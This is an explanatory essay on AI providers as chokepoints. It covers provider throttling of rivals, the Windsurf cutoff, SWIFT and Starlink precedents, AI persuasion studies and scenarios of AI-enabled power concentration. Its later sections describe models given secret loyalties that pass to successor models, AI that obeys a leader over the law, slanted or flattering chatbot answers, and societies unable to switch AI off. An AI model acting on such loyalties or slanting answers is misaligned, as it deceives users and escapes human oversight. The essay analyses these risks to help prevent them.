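A studio that has to use AI may still have several providers to choose from. As with the toll bridge, how much each can charge depends on how good the next-best one is. In Anthropic's table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% on the freelance projects. The studio in the example would have an average cost of about $830 with that model, so Anthropic could charge up to roughly $180 more per project before the studio did better with OpenAI. A better model from OpenAI would shrink that advantage. The ranking also depends on the task. On a test of business workflows in the same table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

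The next-best model is good enough for most cover letters, but it may not be for security. Suppose an attacker's model can find 100 flaws in a bank's software and the bank's model can find only 80 of them. The bank can repair those 80, but the attacker needs just one of the other 20. The bank could therefore come to depend on the one company with the best model, even if that model's advantage would be worth only a few dollars to a job applicant.

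Customers who depend on AI come to depend on one provider when the alternatives are not good enough, are unavailable to them, or cost too much to switch to. The alternatives may not be good enough because one company stays ahead, or may be unavailable because a company or government restricts access. Switching can become too expensive even when several models are equally good, if a firm adopts AI in a hurry to keep up with competitors and builds its work around the first model it tries.

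## How the owner of a chokepoint can use it

Besides charging tolls, the owner of a town's only bridge can use it to help their other businesses. An owner who also runs a haulage firm can win customers by inspecting competitors' lorries slowly, and one who owns an inn can put up a sign directing drivers to it. An AI provider can likewise exclude rivals and steer users' choices. It can also cut people off and monitor what passes through its system. Steering people is harder than cutting them off, which only requires recognising them, because the owner has to know what they are deciding and get them to listen.

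### Slower service for competitors

Many companies that sell AI products rent their model from a competitor. For example, a start-up's coding assistant may run on Claude, while Anthropic sells its own coding assistant, Claude Code. The model's owner could harm its competitors by denying them the model they need. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, calls this danger input foreclosure.

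*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) explains how the provider could make a competitor's product worse without refusing service or changing its own prices. It could put the competitor's requests further back in the queue, so that answers take longer. It could limit how many requests the competitor may send, or how much text the model can consider at once. It could also limit a new feature to its own product for a few months.

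Small delays add up. Suppose a start-up's coding agent sends 40 requests to the model to fix one bug, and each takes three seconds. An extra second per request would lengthen the job from 120 seconds to 160. Customers would see that the start-up's product took a third longer, but not why.

A model provider can easily serve a competitor more slowly than its own product, because each request comes from an account it can identify. The competitor can measure its own delays but not the provider's. A difference in speed may also be innocent, since the provider's product may run in the same data centre as the model. Besanson and Celani therefore propose that auditors send the same requests through both the provider's channel and the competitor's, in the same region and at the same price tier. The auditors would investigate a lasting gap if the provider had no documented reason for it. One example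 is a gap of more than 15% in the slowest responses over seven days.

### When exclusion pays

A provider that drives customers away from a competitor also loses the fees the competitor pays it. Suppose the provider earns $5 a month for each person who uses a start-up's app and $12 for each person who uses its own. If it slows its service to the start-up and 10,000 people leave the start-up's app, it loses $50,000 a month. If 6,000 of them move to the provider's app, it earns $72,000 from them, a net gain of $22,000. If only 4,000 move, it earns $48,000, a net loss of $2,000. It loses far more if the start-up switches to another provider's model and takes its remaining customers with it.

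Besanson (2026), in a companion paper also called *The Inference Bottleneck*, models this trade-off formally. One company supplies AI to several identical rivals and also sells its own app. Each app's quality depends on both the AI service and the developer's own work. The company first sets an access fee and decides how good a service it and its rivals will get. Rivals then decide whether to enter the market, and the apps compete for customers, who tend to prefer better and cheaper apps but do not all choose the same one.

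The company gives itself better service than its rivals if

*α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q*

The left side is what the company's own app gains from a small advantage in service. *α* is the fraction of an app's quality that comes from the AI service, *m* is the profit on each customer of the company's app, *S* is that app's market share, and *s* is each rival's market share.

The right side is the fees the company loses when poor service keeps rivals away. Here *p* is the fee, *q* is the quality of service that rivals get, *ρ* is the probability that a rival enters, and *η* measures how strongly the probability of entry responds to quality. If *η* is 0.5, service that is 10% worse makes a rival about 5% less likely to enter.

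A company has most to gain from discriminating against rivals that use its AI when its own app is very profitable and customers care a lot about the quality of the AI. It has least to gain when access fees are high or rivals can easily leave. By Besanson's figures, Anthropic earned about 80% of its revenue from businesses and developers in early 2026, so it had little reason to give them worse service to promote its consumer chatbot. Discrimination is more likely in coding, because Anthropic's Claude Code competes with tools such as Cursor that use Anthropic's models. Besanson found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic favoured its own tool.

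A two-period version of the model produces an "invest then harvest" pattern, in which the company treats rivals well until they have built their products around its AI, then gives them worse service. Some developers suspected something similar when they thought Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse shortly before Anthropic released its successor. Anthropic denied deliberately moving computing power away from Opus 4.6. Besanson notes that a capacity shortage or a change in customers' requests could have led to the same complaints.

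Another version covers companies that keep their best model from most customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The advantage lasts as long as the company withholds the model. But that result holds only if there is one provider, and Mythos may have had a rival within weeks.

Besanson acknowledges that having a single provider is an important limit of the model, and that software for switching between providers weakens the incentive to discriminate. The paper also describes its figures for particular companies as illustrations, since many of the inputs are judgments. The figures deserve even less weight than illustrations because they do not follow from the formula. With the paper's settings, the gap in service quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, should equal the left side of the condition minus the right. Google's inputs, an *α* of 0.80, a profit of 0.40 and 20 rivals, keep the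 left side below about 0.08 whatever the market shares are, yet the paper gives Google a gap of 0.27. The model can help a regulator decide what to measure, but its ranking of companies is unreliable.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

In June 2025 Anthropic openly restricted access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a company that its competitor OpenAI was reportedly buying. Windsurf sold a coding assistant that could use models from several providers. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of Claude 3.x models with less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. Windsurf could still get some capacity from other companies that ran Claude, but not enough. Mohan said Windsurf had wanted to pay Anthropic for the full amount, The American Bazaar reported.

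Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after news of a takeover by OpenAI. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that computing capacity was limited, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Anthropic preferred to supply customers who would "sustainably be working with us in the future". Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) found the decision striking because, as far as anyone publicly knew, Windsurf was still independent.

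OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the company, and Windsurf's users got full access to Claude again. This fits Kaplan's explanation that Anthropic restricted access mainly because of Windsurf's ownership, although Anthropic may also have had more capacity by then. Anthropic had launched Claude Code only weeks before the restriction, so it stood to gain from a weaker Windsurf whatever its motive. Windsurf could still offer Google's and OpenAI's models, which limited the damage, but a product built around Claude alone might not have survived.

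American law does little to prevent such decisions. Slawson explains that a firm can normally choose its customers, and that the best-known exception is a case about ski areas in Aspen, Colorado. The company that owned three of the four areas stopped offering a joint pass with the fourth, then refused to sell its competitor lift tickets or accept vouchers worth their full cash value. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, partly because it had given up sales to weaken a rival.

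Later courts have read that exception narrowly. In a case against Facebook, the court said that it applies only if the monopolist has dealt with the rival before, still sells the same product to similar customers, and has harming competition as its "only conceivable rationale" for giving up the profit. Windsurf would struggle to meet that standard, because a shortage of computing capacity is a conceivable reason and Anthropic had no monopoly on coding models.

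### What SWIFT let governments see

Governments can also use intermediaries they do not own. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways of doing so. A government can collect information that passes through a network's central points (the "panopticon effect") or stop others from using those points (the "chokepoint effect").

To use a chokepoint, a government needs authority over the company or equipment at the centre, as well as laws and agencies that let it use that authority. It may be able to monitor others without being able to cut them off. The United States, for example, could get data from its internet companies but had few legal means of making them exclude another country. Its leaders also thought an open internet served American interests.

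Both effects appear in the history of SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks but does not move the money itself. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by the New York bank now called Citibank. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries depended on SWIFT, and it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

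In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked to see SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying it was like a telephone operator and that the authorities should ask the banks. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, which made the demand hard to resist, and it secretly supplied records for investigations into terrorist financing. The New York Times revealed the programme in 2006. Some European politicians objected, but the EU eventually accepted it on condition that the United States shared what it learned.

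SWIFT needed records of who had sent what to whom in order to run its service. Investigators wanted the same records, although SWIFT's owners had not set out to build a surveillance system. Techdirt's *Every Despot Needs A Chokepoint* similarly argues that companies centralised internet platforms for profit and governments later tried to control them.

### Disconnecting Iranian and Russian banks

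The Treasury could collect data without disturbing anyone's payments, but disconnecting a bank was a public act that needed more political support. In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. A Senate committee then approved a provision that would have let the US government punish SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. In March the EU prohibited this service, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. Its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called the disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

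Iran's central bank was among those cut off. Iranian negotiators made reconnection a priority in the nuclear talks, and the 2015 agreement included it. Farrell and Newman think the EU would probably not have acted without American pressure, and that the United States might have struggled to make SWIFT act if Europe had firmly opposed it.

In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and threatened SWIFT with sanctions. The EU opposed the sanctions, but SWIFT still removed important Iranian banks from its network, saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. SWIFT followed the government that could hurt it most, even though it was based in the EU.

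After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks in March 2022. It initially left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank because European countries used them to pay for Russian energy. The EU added Sberbank in June. The harm that disconnecting banks would do to its own members limited the EU more than any reluctance by SWIFT to comply.

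Using a chokepoint also encourages people to build a substitute. After Western politicians suggested in 2014 that Russia be cut off, its central bank started its own messaging system. By 2022 Russian banks could use it to message each other, but few foreign banks had joined. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran, the German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called for payment channels independent of Washington. Britain, France and Germany set one up in 2019, but it completed only one transaction before closing in 2023. A threat can prompt work on a substitute years in advance, but a payment network is of little use until other banks join.

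### Elon Musk and Starlink in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces used Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to communicate, fly drones and aim artillery. In September 2022, as they were trying to retake territory around Kherson, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage there, according to three people quoted by Reuters and in Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). No government appears to have ordered the reported shutdown.

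Reuters reported that Elon Musk ordered a Starlink shutdown near Kherson during Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive, and that drones lost their video feeds and Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* says Musk feared that a Russian defeat could lead to nuclear war. The account is not settled, because the sources were unnamed and SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*.

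If this account is right, one person made a military decision for another country during a battle. Iran's banks had weeks of public warning before SWIFT disconnected them, and governments had to agree on a legal measure first. Starlink's users had no such warning and no one to appeal to. A substitute that took even a few days to arrange would have come too late.

### Watching and cutting off AI users

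A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can close an account or block a country within minutes. As with SWIFT, a government may make the decision. American export restrictions, for example, cut off Anthropic's customers. A company can't cut off people who have already downloaded an open-weight model, though it can stop releasing new models.

How much a provider can see depends on where the model runs. Anthropic could not directly see the Defense Department's work with Claude, but the provider of a consumer assistant can usually see much more of what its users do. A SWIFT message shows that one company paid another, while a conversation with an assistant may reveal why someone made a payment and what they plan to do next.

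AI also makes it cheaper to search what a company has stored. Suppose investigators want to check 10 million conversations of 1,000 tokens each. A person reading 200 a day would need 50,000 working days. A model that costs $0.10 per million tokens could read them all for $1,000. It would make mistakes, but staff would only have to check the conversations it picked out.

Privacy laws and contracts can restrict this, as can software that prevents the provider from reading or keeping conversations. In the United States, such protections have gaps when a company cooperates with the government. Boulos (2025) notes in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* that law enforcement bought passengers' flight data from airlines instead of getting warrants, until public scrutiny ended the programme. The Justice Department has also asked Apple to remove apps from its store. Boulos works for a company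 that makes AI agents and would benefit from the access rights the article proposes, but neither example depends on that proposal.

### How well AI persuades in an open conversation

An assistant can steer people by changing which products they see first, and it may also be able to change what they think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

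In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it, and then rated it again. In the first, AI moved their ratings about 13 points towards its side, compared with a control group that talked about something unrelated. Ordinary people moved them about 5 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. Professional canvassers moved them about 7 in a later experiment.

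AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged nearly 300 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When AI had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and people were poor at telling which were false.

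In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. But these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

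### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

These participants were paid to discuss a subject the researchers chose. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to do so within whatever subjects the users raised. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a chatbot they built for everyday use. After participants had spent four weeks getting to know the chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

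For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

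The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's views normally vary, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a referendum. The hidden campaign changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation changed it by 21. The hidden campaign may have had no effect on the vote, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

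The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden campaign had seen any mention of it. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, but 40% of the group still never saw the subject raised. Lack of opportunity can't explain the whole difference between the hidden campaign and an open conversation, though. If the entire effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of an open conversation, so a passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a whole conversation.

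Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some people in the hidden campaign had seen the argument weeks earlier. Opinions faded quickly in the other study, so the open conversation's advantage might have been smaller a month later.

### What this means for hidden influence at scale

A small effect could still matter if one assistant had enough users. If 50 million voters used the same assistant and it moved 1% of them to one side, that side would gain 500,000 votes. In an election with 150 million voters, this would raise its share by a third of a percentage point, enough to change only a very close result. If the effect faded, the assistant would have to influence people again near the election.

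Hidden influence may be stronger when users raise the subject themselves. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden campaign on basic income. More than half of the shift remained three weeks later. An owner might therefore influence people more by slanting answers to questions they already ask, such as what a proposed tax would do, than by slipping politics into a conversation about holidays.

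Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need open persuasion to have a meaningful effect, which users and regulators could respond to more easily. The social media result suggests a possible exception, because a slanted answer may not look like an attempt to persuade. The experiment did not test whether people would notice such a slant or whether it could change a vote.

Crude attempts to slant an AI system's answers are easy to notice. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Outsiders can look for a subtler slant by asking several assistants the same questions, but they would need many examples to distinguish it from ordinary differences between models. It would be even harder to find if the owner slanted answers only for selected users.

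A provider can also influence public debate by deciding whom its model will help. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if rival campaigns rely on the same models, the companies behind those models could refuse to let them argue for one side. The campaign that lost access could switch to another model, but that model might be less persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models generally did better than ordinary campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. If the company with the most persuasive model refused to help a campaign, it could therefore put that campaign at a disadvantage without changing what voters see in their own assistants.

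## Whether control of a widely used AI system could concentrate political power

An AI company that refuses to help one side's campaign might affect an election, but voters can remove the winner at the next one. Researchers use "extreme power concentration" to mean something much harder to undo. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe it as a situation in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

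Control of one AI system could concentrate political power only if four conditions held together. Governments, businesses and the public would have to rely on the system for decisions, work and information. Replacing it would have to be too expensive, slow or risky. Somebody would need central control over how it behaves. And courts, governments, staff and rivals would all have to fail to stop that person from misusing it. People often leave out the last condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated access to AI does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting it must explain why society could not correct the problem.

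In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts put power centralisation among the five most severe and gave it more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, even with practical precautions. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, a far lower threshold than the end of democratic government. The survey also leaves open how power would become concentrated. Researchers have given three main accounts.

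### Elections that no longer decide much

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she imagines a United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, using biased AI systems from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over how much the state will hand out. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else believes.

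80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, also by Hadshar, describes three forces that could reinforce each other. People could use AI to seize existing institutions, or become rich enough to bypass them. The public could also lose its ability to understand what is happening and act together, which the article calls epistemic interference.

The article uses an invented scenario to illustrate how an intermediary could gain political power. A company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on a council that oversees American AI development. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their AI assistants about the merger hear that it serves the national interest, since most of those assistants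 come from the two merging companies. Apex has power without ever holding a majority on the council because almost everything the other members know about a decision reaches them through its systems.

Some of Hadshar's other scenarios need no intermediary. A company or country whose economy grew much faster than everyone else's could end up owning nearly everything, even if others were free to use different AI systems. Hadshar thinks this would probably require a large "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. She says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving.

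### Coups with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses how seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the ministries running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI did their work, a small group could seize power without them.

80,000 Hours describes several ways AI could concentrate political power. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey them personally instead of the law. An executive at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally until the executive called on them. Those models might pass the loyalty on to later models they helped build. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could also take over many military systems at once.

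A secretly loyal model is useful in a coup only if the army or government uses it, so this plan depends on the company's position as a supplier. A company far ahead of its rivals might be one of the few that could supply such systems, and its own models might be the only ones good enough to check its work. The head of state does not need to be a supplier, and Hadshar says a leader could do this even while several equally capable companies competed for the government's business. Changing supplier would not prevent it, because the new models would get the same instructions.

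Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies usually buy new technology slowly. Hadshar argues that after years of delay, an army could rush to buy AI, much as fear of a Nazi bomb sped up the Manhattan Project, and could then have little practice at checking what it buys. She adds that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army believed the coup had already succeeded. If so, a company that controlled what soldiers and the public heard could help a coup succeed even if AI ran only a small part of the army.

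### Institutions that stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it. The paper argues that economies, cultures and governments broadly serve people partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep them educated and cooperative.

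If AI did most of this work, governments and companies would lose that reason. People would also find it harder to influence them, since strikes would achieve nothing if nobody needed the workers. Competition could push governments and companies to rely on AI. A firm that insisted on human decisions would lose customers to faster rivals, and a country that did so might fall behind its enemies.

Solving the problem in one area could make it worse in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they rely on the government's payments and it no longer needs their taxes.

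States that depend on oil revenue offer some evidence. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a democracy. It may have stayed one because its institutions were strong before it found oil, which would be reassuring for other democracies. Or 30% may be too small a share to undermine democracy, in which case Norway is not evidence about a country that gets most of its revenue from AI. Three examples are too few to show which explanation is right.

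The change could begin while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business but their work reflects human values less well, important work could gradually move away from what people want, even with a person still involved.

The process Kulveit and colleagues describe in "Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't require a chokepoint. Employers could replace their staff with AI just as quickly if a thousand small companies sold it. An intermediary matters most in their discussion of culture, where they expect AI to select and interpret much of what people read and watch. A company with most of that audience could deliberately steer culture, but they think culture could also drift in a harmful direction without anyone steering it.

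### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the AI's owners, who would still be human. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would also keep their formal authority. There are only a few dozen of them, so they could agree to limit competition that threatened them all, and truthful AI could warn them in time.

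The reply concludes that gradual disempowerment is convincing mainly if power ends up with a small group of people or if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Its author guesses that a world in which all humans lose power even though AI does what its makers intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate comes from what the author calls rough notes, so the reasoning matters more than the number.

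The reply also makes the strongest case it can for the opposite view. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting models for customers. Buyers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, so companies that sell more honest AI lose business. No small group can end this by agreeing to stop. More competition between AI providers, which makes any one of them easier to avoid, could therefore make this kind of disempowerment harder to prevent.

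*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that giving everyone a personal AI to represent their interests, as some people suggest, would help a little but would not solve the problem. Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could pay for more computing power. A person who sues a large company today faces other humans and may outwit them, but a cheap model would probably lose to an expensive one. A company's many AI systems could also share one strategy, while millions of personal ones would be working for people who wanted different things. The paper argues that people would also need a state designed to protect their influence.

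The reply on gradual disempowerment suggests waiting, because a slow problem leaves time to understand and respond, but that works only if people can see it happening. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control may go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority, and says the idea still needs a formal definition. Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how complex laws become. Until someone tracks such measures, it will be hard to tell ordinary automation from a loss of power.

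### A company, a state or the AI itself

Power could end up with the company that owns an AI system, with a government that commands the company, or with the system itself.

AI founders have worried for years that control of AI could concentrate political power. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk in 2017 to oppose a structure for OpenAI that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to. A company's power over its customers ends when they can move to another supplier, or when a government makes the company change its behaviour.

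A government with authority over several AI companies could concentrate political power even if no single company dominated the market. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites 2025 figures in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the use of language models that businesses build into their own software. All three are American companies, so the US government has legal authority over them. It was able to pressure even SWIFT, which was based in Belgium.

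A safeguard that limits one group's control of an AI system can strengthen another's. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials.

The AI system itself would hold a kind of power if society could no longer switch it off without serious harm, even if the system did not seek power. Suppose a country used AI to run its payments, hospitals and electricity grid, and had lost the people who knew how to run them without it. The government might dislike what the AI was doing but keep it on because people would die if it stopped. Stead and Hobbs list this dependence among the ways concentrated power could become permanent.

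Bypassing the chokepoint in this case would mean doing without AI altogether, which could be very difficult even if switching from one model to another took an afternoon. A second provider would help only if its model did not have the same fault. The Defense Department replaced Claude with other models, so its seven months of work don't show how long it would take to manage without any.

Hadshar does not consider it very important whether humans or AI systems end up with the power, because many of the same changes could lead to either outcome. But the difference does affect how people can respond. Customers can leave a company and voters can remove a government, but a country that depends on AI has to rebuild its ability to work without it.

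### How much governments and the public rely on AI

No AI system yet has Apex's role in the scenario. Different companies supply the AI that armies, businesses and search engines use, and much of government still works without AI.

Reliance on AI systems may matter soonest in how people get information. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that a state loses authority if AI systems determine what citizens see before public institutions have noticed which stories are spreading. In experiments so far, open persuasion has worked far better than hidden persuasion.

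Hadshar thinks that how journalists and the Supreme Court get their information in ten or twenty years may matter more than how the general public does, because journalists and the court can check people in power. A judge who asks an assistant to summarise 400 pages of evidence may never see what it left out, and if the assistant's owner wanted to influence the court, they would need to affect only a few people. The persuasion experiments did not test this kind of influence.

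Obvious abuse could drive users away. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubts that people would trust ChatGPT's answers about OpenAI. Hadshar accepts that people might escape blatant bias by no longer using the system, but she worries more about bias too mild to make everyone leave at once. She also expects events to move so fast that people will need AI to follow them, much as they may need it to defend themselves against other AI.

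### When dependence becomes political power

A government that cannot leave an AI supplier may pay higher prices, as any captive customer would, but it may also stop enforcing its own laws. Suppose the government uses a company's AI system to pay pensions and benefits, and the company breaks a rule at a cost to the public of $2 billion. If cutting the company off would interrupt those payments and cost $5 billion, the company can reasonably expect the government to look for a compromise. Marciniak similarly argues that dependence on chips and cloud computing can limit a state's ability to maintain essential services and enforce its rules.

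Economists described this connection long before AI. Akimitsu cites Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that a large country can encourage smaller ones to depend on its trade and then use their dependence against them. More recently, Luigi Zingales argued that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can use to protect its market.

The pension example assumes that the government can only leave the system running or turn it off. The government might also be able to take over the data centre and keep paying pensions. To do so, it would need the company's engineers to cooperate, or enough documentation and skilled staff of its own to replace them. A government that secured the documentation and staff in advance would have a much stronger position in any dispute, even if it never used them.

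### Who decides how the system behaves

An AI company can change the behaviour of every copy of a model by retraining it, whereas a dictator has to persuade or frighten thousands of officials. One document can strongly affect a model's behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and says that it directly shapes how Claude behaves.

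Anthropic has used its control over Claude partly to limit itself. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. If the training works, Claude could restore some of the protection against coups that would be lost if organisers replaced soldiers with AI.

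But Anthropic can rewrite Claude's constitution, while an army has no such power over its soldiers' consciences. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, objects that a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do. Anthropic also says the document is for its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Outsiders who wanted to rely on Claude's refusals would need a way to check which models the rules covered and whether those rules still applied.

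Central control also has technical limits. A company cannot retrain copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Crude changes to a model's answers, like those made to Grok, are easy to notice. Someone planning a coup would need much more reliable control. 80,000 Hours notes that fear of misalignment might deter them, since the AI could act against them too.

### Whether anyone would stop the misuse

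States have legal and physical force that companies lack. They can fine a company, arrest its executives or enter its data centres. The export restriction on Anthropic's models shows that a government can already stop an AI company from supplying its product. These powers are a strong objection to the idea that a company could take power from a functioning state, at least while the state could manage without the company.

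It is much less reassuring about the state itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes voting as a way for people to limit what a government can do and still stay in office. But people in power can also limit what the public can do, for example by restricting speech, and AI may help them more than it helps their opponents. Courts can intervene, but they are slow. In the dispute over Claude, the first court to decide the merits took six months to rule against the government.

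Staff can refuse orders or report them to the press. They have this power because their employer needs them, so that power shrinks as AI takes over their work. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have depended on generals and senior officials, and company leaders have depended on boards and executives. A leader with loyal AI systems could work around all of them.

Competition between AI companies is currently the best protection. The leading models are close in ability, and Anthropic's lead in computer security was brief, so a company that openly abused its position would lose customers to a rival. But competition can also weaken a company that refuses to take part in something, as Anthropic found with the Defense Department.

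Rival AI companies also protect people less if they act together. Hadshar thinks a group of executives from several companies could hold far too much power even if no company was ahead. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so companies with competing models may need the same few suppliers.

Rival countries have helped end dictatorships. Other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union fell behind countries that ran their economies differently. A single power that dominated the world would face neither threat, although Hadshar is sceptical of claims that any regime would last forever.

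### How a fast lead could remove several protections at once

Cotra warned that a sharp speed-up in AI research could turn one company's lead of a few months into a very large one. That would remove the protection that competition gives now. Governments would have more reason to buy from the leader because every alternative would be much worse. Outside auditors might have no model good enough to find a secret loyalty in the leader's system. Courts and parliaments would have less time to act.

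Multiplying the separate probabilities of the four conditions would underestimate the risk. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

Now suppose there is a one in five chance that some company gains a large, fast lead. With such a lead, each condition has a 90% chance of being met, and without it, 40%. The average for each condition is still 50%, but the chance of all four is now

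*0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.13 + 0.02 = 15%*

These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about each condition can disagree about the overall risk. Nearly seven-eighths of the risk in the example comes from the one case in five where a company pulls far ahead. Someone who thinks such a lead is impossible would put the risk at under 3%.

A fast lead may never happen. 80,000 Hours accepts that automated research might produce only a small burst of progress, or none.

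Slower progress would give institutions more time, but a head of state could still gradually replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeyed no one else, bought from several competing companies. Hadshar thinks the way to prevent this would be for those companies to agree not to supply such systems. Otherwise, any company that refused could lose the contract to another.

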